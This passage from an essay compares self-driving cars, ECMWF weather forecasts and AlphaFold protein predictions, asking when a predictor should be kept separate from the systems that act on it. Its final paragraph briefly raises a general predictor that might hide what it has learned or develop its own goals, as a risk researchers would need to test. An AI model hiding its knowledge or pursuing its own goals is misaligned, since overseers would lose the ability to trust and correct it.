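We can't tell from the crash figures how much of Waymo's safety comes from the readable outputs and the validation layer. Waymo also uses lidar (which measures distance with lasers), radar and detailed maps, while Tesla relies on cameras. Even if Tesla published crash rates for the same roads and counted crashes the same way, the difference could come from the sensors. A fair test of the architecture would compare an end-to-end system with one that has separate stages, using the same sensors, training data and roads for both.

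### One weather forecast for many decisions

*Decisions, decisions…!* (Palmer and Richardson, 2014) explains the general rule behind the wedding planner's threshold of 15 percent. Suppose protection costs *C* and prevents a loss of *L*. A user who protects pays *C* for certain, and one who doesn't loses *pL* on average, where *p* is the chance of bad weather. Protection is therefore worthwhile when *p* is greater than *C*/*L*.

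A user with a protection cost of 2 and a potential loss of 10 should protect when the forecast probability is above 20 percent. For a user with a cost of 1 and a loss of 50, the threshold is 2 percent. If the forecast is 10 percent, the first user should do nothing, because the expected loss of 1 is less than the cost of 2. The second should protect, because the expected loss of 5 is more than the cost of 1. If protection prevents only part of the damage, the loss *L* is the part it prevents.

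The usual measure of a forecast's usefulness, its *potential economic value*, is zero for a user who does no better than by relying on the long-run average, and 1 for a user with perfect forecasts. One of the calibrated forecasters in the discussion of auditing reported 70 percent on 100 days and 10 percent on the other 200, with 90 rainy days in all. A better forecaster splits those 200 days into 100 with a 19 percent chance and 100 with a 1 percent chance. The two users' total costs are:

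| Information | User who acts above 20% | User who acts above 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run average only | 600 | 300 |
| Forecasts of 70% and 10% | 400 | 300 |
| Forecasts of 70%, 19% and 1% | 400 | 250 |
| Perfect forecasts | 180 | 90 |

The first forecaster has a value of 0.48 to the first user, who saves 200 of a possible 420, and no value to the second, who protects every day with or without it. The better forecaster has the same value to the first user but a value of 0.24 to the second. A developer who trained a forecaster only for the first user would have no reason to distinguish the 1 percent days from the 19 percent days.

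Forecasters often estimate probabilities with an *ensemble*, a set of slightly varied forecasts. If a tenth of the forecasts predict heavy rain, users can treat the chance of heavy rain as about 10 percent. Palmer and Richardson compared the ensemble from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) with its most detailed single forecast, for rain in Europe in the summer of 2014. The ensemble was more valuable at every ratio of cost to loss, and the single forecast had no value for users with very high or very low ratios.

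*Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) found a similar pattern in AI forecasts of unusual weather one day ahead. A single forecast had value only for users with ratios between about 0.06 and 0.56, while an ensemble had value from 0.01 to 0.89. The user who acts at 20 percent could have used either, but the one who acts at 2 percent needed the ensemble.

### Why accuracy can stand in for usefulness

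In 1966, the meteorologist Allan Murphy connected these decisions with the Brier score, the squared error of a probability forecast. Suppose users' ratios of cost to loss are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each user would lose 1 in bad weather. If the forecast is *p*, users with ratios below *p* protect, and the rest, a share of 1 − *p*, do not. Let *x* be 1 if the bad weather arrives and 0 if it doesn't. The average cost per user is then:

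*p*²/2 + (1 − *p*)*x* = (*p* − *x*)²/2 + *x*/2

The first term on the right is half the Brier score, and the second doesn't depend on the forecast. Reducing the average Brier score by 0.1 therefore saves each member of this group 0.05 on average. By training a forecaster on the Brier score, developers in effect train it for the decisions of an evenly spread group of users, without having to know who those users are.

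Real users may not be evenly spread across ratios of protection cost to possible loss. If most have cheap protection and large possible losses, the Brier score understates how much mistakes at low probabilities matter. *Probabilistic Transformers for Joint Modeling of Global Weather Dynamics and Decision-Centric Variables* (2026) describes a small model, designed for such decisions, that was more valuable than established ensembles. But the tested models had difficulty with rain and wind when protection cost less than 1% of the possible loss.

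The rule also leaves out some effects of repeated decisions. A user who takes precautions whenever the chance is 2 percent will do so about 50 times for each event that occurs, and staff may start to ignore the warnings. *Assessing the real-world economic value of weather forecasts under compounding extremes* adds penalties for lost trust and for disasters that make each other worse. It finds that a forecast's value depends heavily on assumptions about such combined losses.

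### New models behind the same forecasts

ECMWF has made its forecasts much easier to build on. According to its *Open Data Roadmap*, all its real-time products have had a licence allowing reuse with credit since 1 October 2025, and ECMWF no longer charges for the information itself. It may still charge for delivering some of the data. ECMWF's *Open Data Transition* reports that downloads from its free portal rose from about 100 million files in June 2025 to about 200 million in November. These figures count files rather than people and exclude copies that users got from cloud companies.

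Outside companies have also begun to use the more detailed data. Open-Meteo's *ECMWF transitions to open data* announced that the company would redistribute forecasts on a 9 km grid. ECMWF's earlier free data used a grid of about 28 km and arrived two hours later.

In 2025, ECMWF began running AI models alongside its traditional system, which calculates the weather from physical equations. It started with a single AI forecast and added an ensemble of 51 on 1 July. ECMWF says that the AI ensemble produces forecasts more than 10 times faster than the traditional system and uses about a thousandth of the energy. ECMWF (2025) also reported gains of up to 20 percent on measures such as surface temperature, though at a lower resolution. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports that the single AI forecast stayed accurate for 12 to 24 hours longer in the medium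 range.

The ranking can change at the places where people use the forecasts. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) compared the two ensembles with measurements from weather stations. Before correction, the AI ensemble scored 4.6 percent worse one day ahead and 3.7 percent worse ten days ahead. After statistical correction of both ensembles, the difference was not significant at more than 70 percent of the stations.

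These corrections are useful, but like the sprinkler's raised cut-off, they can do harm once the forecasts improve. Users with their own corrections therefore had a reason to check them when ECMWF upgraded its physical and AI models together on 12 May 2026, even if the files looked the same as before.

ECMWF is also making forecasting itself more integrated. Its AI ensemble still gets its starting conditions from a physics-based system that combines observations with an earlier forecast. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes a system, now starting to run in real time, that produces forecasts directly from observations. This system is also end-to-end, but its output is a forecast rather than an action. The wedding planner can use the new forecasts without knowing about the change, as long as they keep their meaning and accuracy.

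No one has measured the performance gap directly by training a whole weather model for a single user, such as a wedding planner, and doing so would hardly be worth the expense. It is cheaper to correct or extend the shared forecast for one purpose. ECMWF is also exploring ways for AI agents to find and use its data, according to *From question to forecast* (2026). If this works, people will build AI agents on a public forecaster's predictions, much as proponents of separation imagine.

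### Protein structures as a public resource

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, which folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does. Finding that shape by experiment can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts it from the sequence of amino acids and gives a confidence score for each part of the structure. DeepMind released the code and 365,000 predicted structures in July 2021 (Hill and Stein, 2026, *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*). A year later the public database had more than 200 million.

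More than 3 million researchers in over 190 countries have used the AlphaFold database, according to Hassabis, Jumper and colleagues (2025) in *AlphaFold*. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, linked 550,000 publications to AlphaFold 2, directly or through chains of citations. They estimate that 218,000 of these used some part of AlphaFold 2 in their methods, which is better evidence of reuse than a passing citation.

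Hill and Stein give an example of a use of AlphaFold that would have been hard to plan for. The biochemist Andrea Pauli was trying to understand how sperm and egg cells fuse in zebrafish. AlphaFold, which DeepMind built without having to know anything about fertilization in zebrafish, predicted the shape of a protein that nobody had connected with reproduction. Pauli's team then suspected that the protein joined two other sperm proteins to recognize the egg, and did experiments to confirm the idea.

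Two studies of AlphaFold's effect on experimental work seem to conflict. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson found that researchers who built on AlphaFold submitted new experimental structures at a rate 45 to 49 percent higher than a comparison group. Hill and Stein found that the total rate of such experiments barely changed. Both can be right if adopters did more experiments while others did fewer, or if the most productive laboratories were more likely to adopt AlphaFold. The first study matched researchers on their earlier records to make the groups more comparable, but matching can't remove every difference. Google DeepMind supported that study, but the Innovation Growth Lab carried it out and kept control of the methods and analysis.

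AlphaFold's predictions have complemented experiments more than they have replaced them. Researchers who have measured how a protein crystal scatters X-rays need a rough model of the protein to help interpret the data, and they can now start from a prediction. NBER's *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation* (2026), a summary of Hill and Stein's work, reports that by the end of the study, researchers started from a prediction for more than half of the structures without a similar solved protein. An error in the prediction matters less here because the researchers then compare the model with their measurements.

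Hill and Stein also compared proteins whose structures were unknown before AlphaFold with those already solved by experiment. Other research on the first group rose by 16 to 25 percent relative to the second, and by more than 35 percent by 2024. A relative increase doesn't necessarily mean more research in total. If papers on the first group rose from 100 to 108 while papers on the second fell from 100 to 90, the relative increase would be 20 percent, but the total would fall by two. *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* found a similar shift in 248,191 later papers, including more attention to human genes that researchers had neglected.

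Hill and Stein found no such shift in early drug development, at least in public data, which leave out many of the experiments companies run. Knowing a protein's shape isn't enough to determine whether blocking it would treat a disease. A predictor can make one step much easier while the next remains slow, so the number of people using it is a poor guide to how many finished products will follow.

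### Licences and direct design

Newer versions of AlphaFold give outside builders fewer options. Hassabis and colleagues describe AlphaFold 3, which predicts how proteins interact with other molecules, including most drugs, and a server that lets non-commercial researchers use it. Isomorphic Labs, a drug company that helped develop AlphaFold 3, has its own system for designing drugs. Predictions about how a drug binds are especially valuable to drug companies, but because of the server's restriction, a commercial rival needs a separate agreement or another model. The owner of a predictor can therefore keep some of its most valuable uses for itself, even if the predictor is technically reusable.

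Design can also require more than prediction. AlphaFold predicts the shape a given sequence will make, but someone designing a protein starts with a function and needs a sequence. A scaffold could propose many sequences and run AlphaFold on each. But with 20 possible amino acids in each position, changing ten positions gives about 10 trillion sequences, so the scaffold needs a good way to choose which to try.

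DeepMind's AlphaProteo designs proteins that bind tightly to a chosen target. A developer could use AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, to check the shapes of those designs. To measure the effect of keeping prediction separate from design, researchers could give the same computer time to a direct design model and to a search guided by AlphaFold, then ask a laboratory to test 100 designs from each. If 20 designs from the direct model bound their target and only 10 from the search did, a company that needed 20 successes would pay for twice as many tests with the separate predictor.

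### The three systems compared

| | Self-driving cars | Weather forecasts | Protein structures |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Users of each predictor** | One planner, and sometimes the developer's own simulator and grading software | Many people, companies and programs | More than 3 million researchers |
| **Interface** | Private, and changes with the car's software | Standard quantities, but corrections may need updating | Sequence in, structure and confidence out |
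| **Performance lost by separation** | 2.8 points out of 100 in one research comparison | Probably small if users receive probabilities, but not directly measured | None if the user wants the structure itself, unmeasured for design |
| **Ease of audit** | Difficult, because perception, forecasts and planning affect one another | Easy for common weather, slow for rare extremes | Easy where an experiment supplies the answer |

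The pattern is roughly what one would expect from the net option value. A car company gains little from a forecast that other companies could use, so even a small improvement in driving can justify integrating prediction with action. A weather service or protein database has so many users that no developer could train a model for each. Stable interfaces help attract those users, which makes the interfaces harder to change.

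Prediction is also harder for cars because other drivers respond to what the car does. If the car edges into a junction, another driver may let it in, so the planner needs a forecast for each action the car might take. Rain falls whether or not the painter goes to work, and a protein folds the same way whatever AlphaFold predicts. Weather and protein predictors therefore mostly avoid the problem of forecasts that change what they predict.

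Weather forecasts and protein structure predictions can also be checked against a steady supply of correct answers. Weather stations report every day, and Hill and Stein counted 61,638 experimental protein structures, excluding duplicates, that researchers deposited between 2017 and early 2024, or more than 8,000 a year. In a regular competition, judges compare predictions with experimental structures that the competitors haven't seen. If AlphaFold had replaced these experiments, its predictions would have become harder to check just as more people came to rely on them.

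All three predictors are narrow. A weather model forecasts a fixed list of quantities, and AlphaFold 2 answers one kind of question. A general predictor would also have to answer questions such as "Will this company's new safety policy work?" People may disagree about what counts as success, and it may take years to find out the answer. The predictor's interface would be language, which is much harder to keep fixed than a temperature in degrees.

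A weather model also learns from measurements of the atmosphere rather than from people's attempts to persuade or deceive one another. Its success is therefore weak evidence about whether a general predictor would imitate the people in its training data, hide what it has learned or develop goals of its own. It doesn't test whether an owner could stop misuse either, since a rain forecast is much less useful to a criminal than an expert answer to any question. To test these risks, researchers would need a predictor that learns about people and answers open-ended questions, with AI agents acting on its answers.
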